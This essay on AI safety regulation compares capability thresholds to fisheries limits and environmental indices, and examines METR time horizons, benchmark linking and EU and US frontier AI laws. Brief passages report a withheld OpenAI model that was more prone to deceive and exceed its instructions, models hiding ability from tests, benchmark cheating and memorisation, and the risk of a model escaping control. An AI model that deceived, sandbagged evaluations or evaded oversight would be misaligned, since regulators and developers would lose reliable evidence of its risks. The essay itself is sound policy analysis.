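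Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that outlook. This is a reason to be cautious about its grades. There is less reason to doubt the weakened pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, just as a country that cuts its catch alone may leave more fish for its neighbours to take. But if each company waits for the others, nobody pauses. Governments that share a fish stock try to solve this problem by agreeing on a total catch and dividing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support having the option of a pause that binds several companies and countries. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals don't define what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.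 A harvest control rule specifies at least the first two for cuts in fishing.

California law gives the frameworks some legal force. A large developer must publish its framework and comply with it, but may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can therefore legally relax a threshold just before a model reaches it. A six-month wait before any relaxation takes effect would make this much harder, and developers could still tighten their thresholds immediately.

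### The model OpenAI held back

Even without a legal limit, a company can act against its short-term interest. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its instructions to complete a task.

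Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The case supports both views. Alignment tests stopped a commercial release, so they can affect decisions even though they are imperfect. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and chose to respect the result. Nobody outside the company could have required it to do so, and a company that needs the revenue more may ignore its own results.

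### How far below the danger to put the trigger

A fishery's trigger sits above its limit because the number to worry about is falling. An AI trigger has to sit below the danger level because capability is rising. It needs a margin for measurement error, as in fisheries, and another for what happens while the regulator is responding:

trigger = danger level / (exp(1.645σ) × 2^(response time / doubling time))

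Suppose the measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Using the haddock σ of 0.2 gives a margin for error of 1.39. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent estimate suggests, and a regulator needs three months to respond, capability grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or 1.78, in that time. Multiplying the two factors gives a total margin of about 2.5. If a time horizon of 100 hours were dangerous, the trigger would have to be at about 40 hours.

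These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has established which time horizon would be dangerous, and σ may be much larger for AI than for haddock. The table shows how the total margin changes with σ and the response time, with the doubling time held at 3.6 months.

| Response time | Total margin with σ = 0.2 | Total margin with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 4.4 | 7.2 |
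| 12 months | 14 | 23 |

A regulator that takes a year to act needs a trigger so low that it would probably catch many harmless models. Responding faster therefore does more to keep the rule reasonable than measuring better. Gaps between tests also add to the delay. If developers test only new releases and those arrive every two months, the worst-case delay in the main example rises from three months to five, and the margin rises from 2.5 to 3.6.

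At this rate of growth, a model crosses the trigger about 4.7 months before it reaches the danger level. Three of those months are for the response, so allowing for measurement error means acting only 1.7 months earlier. If capability doubled every two years, the same allowance would mean acting more than 11 months earlier.

But the formula only covers random error. If tests bring out only half of what a model can do, because the model hides its ability or the testers use it badly, every reading will be half what it should be. The margin would then need to double again, to about 5.

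### Numerical limits or safety cases

Some people would rather not rely on a fixed number for decisions this serious. The main alternative is a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must already have one. An AI developer's safety case might argue that a model can't do serious harm, that its safeguards would prevent that harm, or that staff would notice in time.

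Supporters of numerical limits want a rule that is hard to negotiate away. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the leading companies adopt measurable thresholds, because outsiders can then see when a promise applies. A number also holds every company to the same test and makes it possible to decide within days. Critics raise objections familiar from other indicators: developers will aim to score just below the threshold, and a model can pass every test while being dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test.

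A safety case can take account of how a model is deployed. Two models with the same score may deserve different treatment if one runs behind strong filters and anyone can download the other. A safety case also requires the developer to show that its model is safe, so missing evidence counts against release, whereas a numerical limit can't trigger any action if nobody runs the test.

A developer writing its own safety case knows which conclusion it wants, and this can bias the argument. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case had been completed the year before. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. METR's reviewers saw a milder version of this problem in Anthropic's risk report, which they thought was probably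 right but poorly supported.

Whether to set a numerical limit depends largely on whether some number closely tracks the harm. Such a limit therefore suits a bounded hazard, such as help with a specified weapon, better than it suits misalignment, for which a regulator has to judge several kinds of evidence together.

For the harder risks, a sensible rule would set a low numerical threshold. A developer whose model crossed it would have to submit a safety case to an independent reviewer, and could not release the model until the reviewer accepted the case. A false alarm would then waste only some time and reviewing effort. Internal use would need its own conditions, because a model can do damage inside the company before its release.

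### Limits learned from past collapses

Fisheries scientists can set numerical limits because they have watched many stocks shrink. For whiting in the Celtic Sea and nearby waters, ICES (2025) sets B_lim at 36,571 tonnes, the level in 2008, which is the lowest from which scientists have seen the stock recover. The haddock's limit is also the lowest level on record. Both limits are based on what scientists have observed, so neither marks the point at which the stock would collapse. A stock that falls below such a limit can collapse, as the northern cod off Newfoundland did.

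Experts still disagree about these limits, even with decades of data. An ICES workshop found that estimates of B_lim were inconsistent from stock to stock, and that many were below 10% of the size the stock would have without fishing. It proposed simpler rules, which would have set the limit for about two-thirds of the main stocks as a fraction of their unfished size. Participants at a second workshop, described by ICES (2022), raised concerns, including that small populations may breed less successfully than scientists had thought, which would make a low limit more dangerous than it looked.

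AI has no record of this kind, since no model has yet caused a catastrophe to work backwards from. A regulator could copy the whiting rule and set the limit at the most capable model that has been widely used for a year without disaster. But every new frontier model would exceed that limit on release. The rule could reasonably require extra testing for models over the limit, but banning them would stop progress altogether. A year without disaster is also weaker evidence than a recovered fish stock, because it may only mean that the safeguards held or that nobody seriously tried to misuse the model.

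The gap is narrower for some hazards. Cyberattacks are common and vary in size, so regulators can learn from many small failures how much a given ability adds to the damage. They can't do this for a model that escapes human control, because the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

When boats stop fishing, the stock can grow back, and regulators can use the same number to decide when to reopen the fishery. Pausing an AI model doesn't make it less capable, so its score can't fall back below the trigger. The rule therefore has to specify what else would end the pause, such as safeguards that withstand a fixed number of attacks by independent testers. If the developer has already published the model's weights, a pause comes too late, because people can keep using their copies.

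## Keeping a measure comparable while the technology changes

A legal threshold assumes a particular way of measuring. If the method changes, the number in the law can mean something different even though nobody has amended it. Environmental statisticians have dealt with this for decades, as better instruments and new data replaced old ones. AI evaluators have less time, because a test that every model fails today may be too easy for most models in two years.

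### What a new method did to the EPI

The EPI's builders keep revising it. The 2024 edition had 58 indicators and covered 180 countries, according to The Human Quest. The 2026 edition covers 177 countries and almost certainly has 47 indicators. State of the Planet, the news site of Columbia's climate school, gives that number, as does the release notice on AlphaGalileo, and Columbia helps to produce the index. UNU-CPR's *Launch of the 2026 Environmental Performance Index*, an event page from a United Nations research centre, mentions 50.

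Such changes make ranks hard to compare. A country rises three places if three countries above it drop out of the ranking. A government whose country ranks badly can also blame the method, as India's has.

A change in method can change scores too. The average country score rose 7.5 points, from 42.0 in the 2022 edition to 49.5 in the 2024 edition. The Human Quest reports that the 2022 average is 45.5 when recalculated with the 2024 method. So 3.5 points of the rise came from the change in method and 4.0 from better results.

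The builder can recalculate earlier scores by applying the new formula to data from those years. This is the cleanest remedy, but it works only if someone collected the data at the time. *The Environmental Performance Index celebrates 25 years* (2026), from CIESIN, a data centre at Columbia, announces an archive of every edition since the 2000 pilot. Researchers can use the archive to rerun old calculations, but it can't supply data that were never collected, such as missing river samples. Satellite images are a partial exception, because new software can extract new information from old images.

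Recalculating scores also means judging the past by present standards. The 4.0 points measure progress as defined in the 2024 edition. A government that spent 2022 working on something the builders later stopped measuring gets no credit for that work.

### Joining two baskets of goods

When the old data don't exist, statisticians can use chain-linking, the standard method for price indices. The basket of goods in a price index has to change as people stop buying some goods and start buying others. Statisticians price the old and new baskets in the same year and join the two series there.

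Suppose the old basket costs 100 in 2024 and 104 in 2025. The new one costs 80 in 2025 and 84 in 2026. Comparing 100 with 84 would suggest that prices fell by 16%. Chain-linking uses only the change within each basket:

index for 2026 = 104 × (84 / 80) = 109.2

Prices therefore rose by 4% in the first period, 5% in the second and 9.2% overall.

For AI, the overlap would be a model tested on both the old test and the new one. The link works well if results on the two tests differ by the same factor for every model. In METR's January 2026 revision of its time horizons, the factor varied between models.

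### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give a task length of 60 minutes. The professionals know little about the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" means two hours for a new hire rather than for someone who knows the code.

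METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and checks whether it succeeded honestly. Longer tasks usually have lower success rates, and METR fits a curve to the pattern:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. At the 50% point the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). If a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, it is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same model's horizon at 80% reliability is only about 26 minutes, so a threshold in hours means little unless it also states the success rate.

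The time horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI spends on it, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The time horizon also doesn't show how much success varies between tasks. GPT-5's time horizon on METR's original task set was about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

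### Old models with new scores

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and moved to different testing software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some had confusing instructions or were easy to cheat on. The table compares five models' time horizons, in minutes, before and after these changes.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
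| GPT-4 (a late-2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

None of these models had changed, but GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour legal threshold before the revision and above it afterwards.

The last column shows why chain-linking would be risky here. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 114 minutes on the old tasks, and METR didn't retest it. Its score on the new scale would be 177 minutes if linked through GPT-5, 126 through Opus 4.5, and 48 through GPT-4. Much of this variation may be noise, since the plausible range for GPT-5 on the new tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes. But METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which no single conversion factor can correct for.

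The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth per year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For the longer trend from 2019, METR joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series without adjusting for the change of tasks, and got the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. If the new tasks had lowered those three models' estimates as they lowered GPT-4's, the long trend would have been somewhat steeper.

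### Why the measurement is getting harder

By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set had too few tasks that the best models failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, used a harder set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

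Human comparisons take a lot of labor when tasks are long. If four people each attempted fifty 40-hour tasks, the work would take 8,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time employee. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. According to Faisal, human times in the November set are mostly estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size equals a little over four months of growth at the November rate. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people,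 a bias that remains untested.

Progress is also hard to measure on work that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But a grade like "borderline" has no unit, so it can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

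### What a late figure costs

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the understatement in an old figure is

present value / old value = 2^(age of the figure / doubling time)

If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, and a two-year-old figure by a factor of about 100. These factors depend heavily on the doubling time, which varies with the tasks and the period. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, for example, applies METR's idea to another benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months.

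| Series | Doubling time | Understatement after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| WeirdML, 2023 to early 2026 | 4.8 months | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |
| METR's January revision, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| METR's November update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The WeirdML series also gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 14.5 hours, about four times METR's revised estimate. Time horizons measured on different task sets can therefore grow at roughly the same pace but differ in length, so a threshold in hours has to specify the task set.

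A biennial environmental index can tolerate much longer delays. State of the Planet reports that American greenhouse gas emissions fell by 9.6% between 2014 and 2024. That is about 1% a year, so a figure two years old is only about 2% too high. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. At the November rate, the frontier moves about 9% in two weeks, nearly as much as American emissions changed in a decade.

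The emissions data in the EPI's 2026 edition end in 2024. If the next edition comes out in 2028, those data will be four years old by the time they are replaced. Using four-year-old data would mean an error of about 4% for American emissions, but an error of about ten-thousandfold for a quantity that kept doubling every 3.6 months.

A regulator can turn this around and give each figure an expiry date:

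maximum age = doubling time × log2(tolerable error factor)

With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a regulator that can tolerate a measurement too low by a factor of 2 needs a new one every 3.6 months. If it can tolerate only a factor of 1.5, it needs a new one about every two months. These intervals change if the doubling time changes.

The tenfold yearly growth is in the length of tasks, so it doesn't mean that AI becomes ten times as dangerous each year. Nor does difficulty rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes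 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

### Metrics without a known doubling time

AI capabilities have grown fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. Developers can train a model on millions of problems when a program can mark the answers, but they can't easily do this for choosing a research direction.

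Practical gains can also be smaller than the benchmark trend suggests. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave people eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers one task and less than a year of progress, so it doesn't contradict the time-horizon trend.

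In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work to calculate the length of real tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

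The gap in level is believable, because METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The slower growth is less convincing, because employees choose which tasks to give the models and probably choose harder ones as the models improve. If so, the set of tasks changes every month, and the success rate could stay level while the models got better. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

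For most safety metrics, nobody has shown exponential growth or decline. The Future of Life Institute's score for OpenAI barely changed between the last two editions of its index. Rates of cheating or successful jailbreaks can change a lot between two models, but they rise as well as fall, and they can't keep doubling because they can't exceed 100%. The tenfold figure is therefore no reason to treat such results as worthless after a year. They go out of date when the developer releases another model, however much time has passed.

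### Tests that run out

Capability scores that are percentages eventually approach a ceiling of 100%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, appeared in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that rise may be due to the tools the newer model could use. The score has grown about ninefold in under two years, but it can grow by only about another third, however good the models become. The exam's makers have already issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, so the replacement also has little room left.

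SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, lost its value for other reasons as well. In February 2026, OpenAI said that models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so a very high score can be a sign of memorisation rather than skill. For example, if the tests for a tenth of the problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect model that had never seen the problems would score 90%, and a model that scored 95% would probably have memorised some of the expected solutions.

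The shape of the scoring curve explains why a test stops being informative before anyone reaches 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the curve behind its capabilities index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and s is the slope, which controls how sharply the test separates models with capabilities near D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72%. From 160 to 170, it rises only from about 96% to 99%, a difference that random error can easily hide.

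WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08. Its expected scores are 39% at a capability of 140 and 59% at 150, so it separates similar models less well. But it stays useful for longer, because a model at 160 should still score only about 76%. Someone designing a test for a regulator has to choose between precision now and a longer useful life.

### Linking tests through the models that took both

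The curve comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It lets evaluators link an old test to a new one without assuming a constant ratio between their scores.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and the older one has a difficulty of 130. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 130. Model B scores 88%, which puts its capability about 20 points higher, at 150. Model B also takes the new test and scores 27%, so the new test's difficulty must be about 10 points above B's capability, at 160. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 170. Models A and C have never taken the same test, but both are now on the same scale, 40 points apart.

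Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The estimated capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons, which is good evidence that the scale measures something real.

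The method assumes that a single number describes a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is false. They found that Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If the only model that had taken two sets of tests were unusually good at coding, its specialism would distort every comparison between the two sets.

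Linking old and new tests also requires informative scores. A model that gets everything right on the old test could be slightly or far above the test's level. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Few models have done well on new benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. If models have memorised an old test, their inflated scores will also distort the new scale.

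Scores can change even on a well-linked scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. Each time it adds results, it can re-estimate all the other scores, so an old model's score may change without anyone retesting it. This is an improvement for research, but a law that used the index would have to specify which edition it meant. Otherwise, a model could cross a legal threshold because of new test results for other models.

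Linking suits capability tests better than safety tests, because capability scores tend to rise together. Wang and colleagues found that scores on different kinds of safety test often don't, so a combined safety scale would have little meaning. Linking an old jailbreak test to a newer one might work, since they measure similar things. But developers patch the jailbreaks they know about, so an old test can become easy to pass while safeguards remain weak against new attacks. A link through newer models would then overrate those safeguards.

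### Going back to measure again

In principle, AI evaluators can run a 2023 model on a 2026 test, whereas ecologists cannot re-measure the cod stocks of 1980 with better nets. If evaluators had a complete collection of old models, they could recalculate the entire series and would mostly not need chain-linking.

AI evaluators have so far made limited use of the ability to retest older models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January. Some were no longer publicly available, others needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and METR left out some because they had been far from the frontier. Outside testers cannot run a withdrawn model, though its developer may still have a copy. A regulator could require developers to keep the weights of every major model, together with the instructions and tools used in official tests, and let approved evaluators run them. This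 would be far cheaper than reconstructing the missing results later.

Rerunning an old model with new tools shows what it can do now, which may be more than anyone could get from it at release. METR's change of software gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. On the same old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's result rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. METR attributes only a small share of its revision to the software, and three models did about equally well under both systems on the new tasks. But the two systems were fairly similar, and much better tools could make a larger difference.

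Ecosystems and AI also differ in when a change shows up. A forest cut into small patches can go on losing species for decades, so this year's species count understates the eventual damage. Ecologists therefore have to track the pressures on the forest as well as its current state. An AI model can do new things the day its developer releases it or a user finds a better way to run it. An annual survey suits the forest reasonably well but could miss several generations of models.

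Events should therefore trigger AI testing. A developer would test each major model before release, and again when it gains important new tools or when outsiders show that it can do much more than the last test found. Between those events, the expiry date limits how long a regulator should treat one model's time horizon as a guide to the frontier. When evaluators replace a test, they should run several models of different ability on both versions, because someone who had rerun only GPT-4 would have got a very different impression of METR's revision.

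## How governments use and ignore indicators

An accurate, up-to-date indicator can still change nothing. Researchers who study how policymakers use evidence distinguish three kinds of use. Use is instrumental when the indicator changes a decision, as when a city closes a road because a nearby monitor shows too much particle pollution. Use is conceptual when the indicator changes how people think about a problem, perhaps years before any decision. Use is political when people cite the indicator to defend a position they already hold.

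### What studies of indicator use have found

Sébastien, Bauler and Lehtonen (2014) studied composite indices of sustainable development in EU policymaking and energy indicators in Britain. In both cases the indicators failed as direct input to decisions, but they had conceptual and political effects. The composite indices, for example, helped people argue for a particular vision of sustainable development. The quality of an indicator mattered less than who used it and the political situation at the time, so better measurement may not lead to better policy.

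*Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann et al., 2022) reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and 2021. It found that the goals had mostly changed how governments and other organisations talked about sustainable development, and had rarely changed laws or budgets.

Neither work gives a percentage for each kind of use, and it would be hard to count the decisions that an indicator could have influenced but didn't. Still, a decision based on a number usually leaves a written record, while a change in someone's thinking often doesn't. This should make instrumental use the easiest kind to find, so its rarity in these studies is probably real.

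But both works are about indicators and goals with little legal force. People call a number a standard once it becomes a legal limit, and research on sustainability indicators rarely covers standards. The findings therefore apply much better to rankings and voluntary goals than to pollution limits.

### India's low rank and New Zealand's high ones

In 2022 the EPI ranked India last of 180 countries. Two days later, India's environment ministry rejected the result, saying the index rested on "surmises and unscientific methods" (The Wire, 2026). The ministry complained that the EPI had changed its methods and the weight it gave some indicators, and that it ignored India's low historical emissions. It also objected to a new indicator that projected 2050 emissions from the previous ten years' trend. The EPI's lead scientist replied that the index had always ranked countries on current conditions,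 not on past emissions or policy intentions, and offered to work with the ministry.

Some of these objections were reasonable. Extending a ten-year trend to 2050 is harsh on a country whose economy is growing quickly from a low base. Whether historical emissions should count depends on the index's purpose, so better data can't settle it. But climate doesn't seem to be the main reason for India's low position. In the 2026 edition, India ranks 130th on climate, 171st on ecosystems and 174th on environmental health, out of 177 countries. A government that wanted to use the index to set priorities could have disputed the climate indicators and still acted on air quality.

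By rejecting the whole index, the ministry also made it harder to cite India's improvement on it. According to The Wire, India's score rose by 7.47 points in ten years, based on the EPI builders' recalculation of the older data with their current method.

The 2010 Environmental Performance Index (EPI) ranked New Zealand well for fresh water. Stevens et al. report that freshwater scientists found flaws in the water indicator and challenged the country's prime minister for misusing the rank. The EPI's builders then reviewed the indicator and left it out of later editions.

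The dairy industry director who cited New Zealand's place in the Legatum Prosperity Index was also relying on weak data. Stevens et al. note that the index includes modelled water figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The organisation warned that treating those figures as a final product could lead to "incorrect assumptions", and described coverage problems for New Zealand and several other highly ranked countries.

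India's bad rank gave its ministry a reason to look for faults in the EPI's method. New Zealand's prime minister had no such reason because his or her country ranked well. Outside scientists found the fault instead, which they could do because the EPI had published its method. In this case, political use of the index accidentally led to its improvement.

### Numbers that officials have to act on

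American air quality limits are much harder to ignore. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets an annual limit for fine particles, which it lowered from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024. An area breaks the limit if its last three annual means average more than that. An area with annual means of 8, 9 and 11 would break it, because they average 9.3, even though only one of the three years was above 9.

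The state must then write a plan to clean up the air. If it fails to produce an adequate one, federal law sets two penalties. After 18 months, anyone who builds a large new source of pollution in the area has to cut existing emissions by twice as much as the new source will add. Six months after that, the state can lose federal highway money.

When officials can't ignore a number like this one, its opponents try to change it. Few people would go to court over a country's place in the EPI, but in late 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked a federal court to strike down its own lower limit.

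The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, gives legal force to a weighted sum. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from one tonne of it with the damage from one tonne of a common refrigerant, CFC-11. A country's total for a group of chemicals is

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

and the treaty caps this total. In the group called halons, which people used to put out fires, halon-1301 has a weight of 10 and halon-1211 a weight of 3. Under a cap, a country that gave up three tonnes of halon-1301 could make ten more tonnes of halon-1211, but it could not make more CFCs, because they belong to another group.

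As in any composite index, the weights determine how much of one component counts as equal to another, but these weights have a physical basis. Governments also deliberately keep them stable. Later scientific estimates for halon-1301 are well above 10, but the treaty still uses the original value of 10, which makes the calculation less accurate but the obligation more predictable.

Countries have phased out nearly all production of the chemicals the treaty first covered, but the weighting alone doesn't explain this. A small number of companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes, the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and a fund paid poorer countries' costs.

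INFORM, an index of the risk of humanitarian crises, has budgetary influence but no legal force. The European Commission consults it when dividing up humanitarian aid, along with a separate assessment of forgotten crises and the judgement of its field staff. INFORM scores each country from 0 to 10 on three dimensions and combines them with a geometric mean:

risk = (hazard × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

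A country with scores of 8, 6 and 5 has a risk of 6.2. If better hospitals and emergency services cut the last score to 1, the risk falls to 3.6. If there is no hazard, the risk is zero. That makes sense here, because a poor country that never has floods, earthquakes or wars doesn't need help to recover from them.

The 2024 version of INFORM combined 74 indicators for 191 countries. A JRC audit found that its scores and risk categories remained stable when the auditors changed the weights, formulas and treatment of missing data. That is reassuring for anyone who uses the index to allocate money, but the JRC also leads the scientific work on INFORM, so the audit was not fully independent.

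In all three cases, somebody needs the number to do a task. A state has to know whether it needs a clean-up plan, a treaty member has to know how much it may produce, and an aid official has to divide a budget. In each case, the users also accepted the method of calculation before they saw the result. The EPI has a published method too, but no official's task depends on a country's rank.

This doesn't prove that legal force makes a number effective. Governments may make numbers legally binding only for problems they have already decided to tackle. If so, writing an AI metric into law would achieve less than the ozone treaty suggests, unless legislators also wanted to act on the result.

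### What AI law asks for

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The comparison includes the EU's rules and the two American state laws that resemble each other most.

| Law | Numbers | Written judgments | Disclosure | Status in December 2026 |
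|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Compute line; measurable risk tiers, which the developer defines | Report on each model, arguing that its risks are acceptable | Mostly to the European Commission's AI Office, with some published summaries | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Compute and revenue lines; definition of catastrophic harm | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Published framework and model reports; incident reports to the state | In force since January 2026 |
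| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 |

The compute thresholds only decide which models or companies a law covers. California's definition of catastrophic risk also contains numbers, but they describe the scale of harm, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. No evaluation scores a model by the number of people it would injure, so the developer has to judge whether its model could contribute to harm on that scale.

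The EU's Code comes closest to requiring a safety number. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and developers who don't sign it have to show compliance another way. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, such as levels of a dangerous capability, and say which tiers they would accept. But each developer chooses the values for its own tiers, so two companies could put the same score in different tiers and both follow the Code.

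New York's law was originally stricter than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, amendments made the two laws largely identical in scope and main requirements. Both states considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement, CSIS reports, while Illinois kept it in the law it passed this year.

None of the three laws in the table sets a score that a model must reach before release. Moses (2026) criticizes California for this in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. CSIS suggests a political explanation: American states rejected the most demanding bills and passed modest ones close to what companies already did.

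AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with disclosure because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to avoid this dilemma, because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. Starting with disclosure seems sensible given how quickly AI tests stop being useful, but it depends on officials being able to check the evidence and having a reason to read it.

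### What authorities have done with the reports

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

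So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose a systemic risk. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

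Uuk also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask EU leaders to make sure that the Commission's questions lead to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines or removal from the market. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. With 36 people, the EU could probably check only a few in depth.

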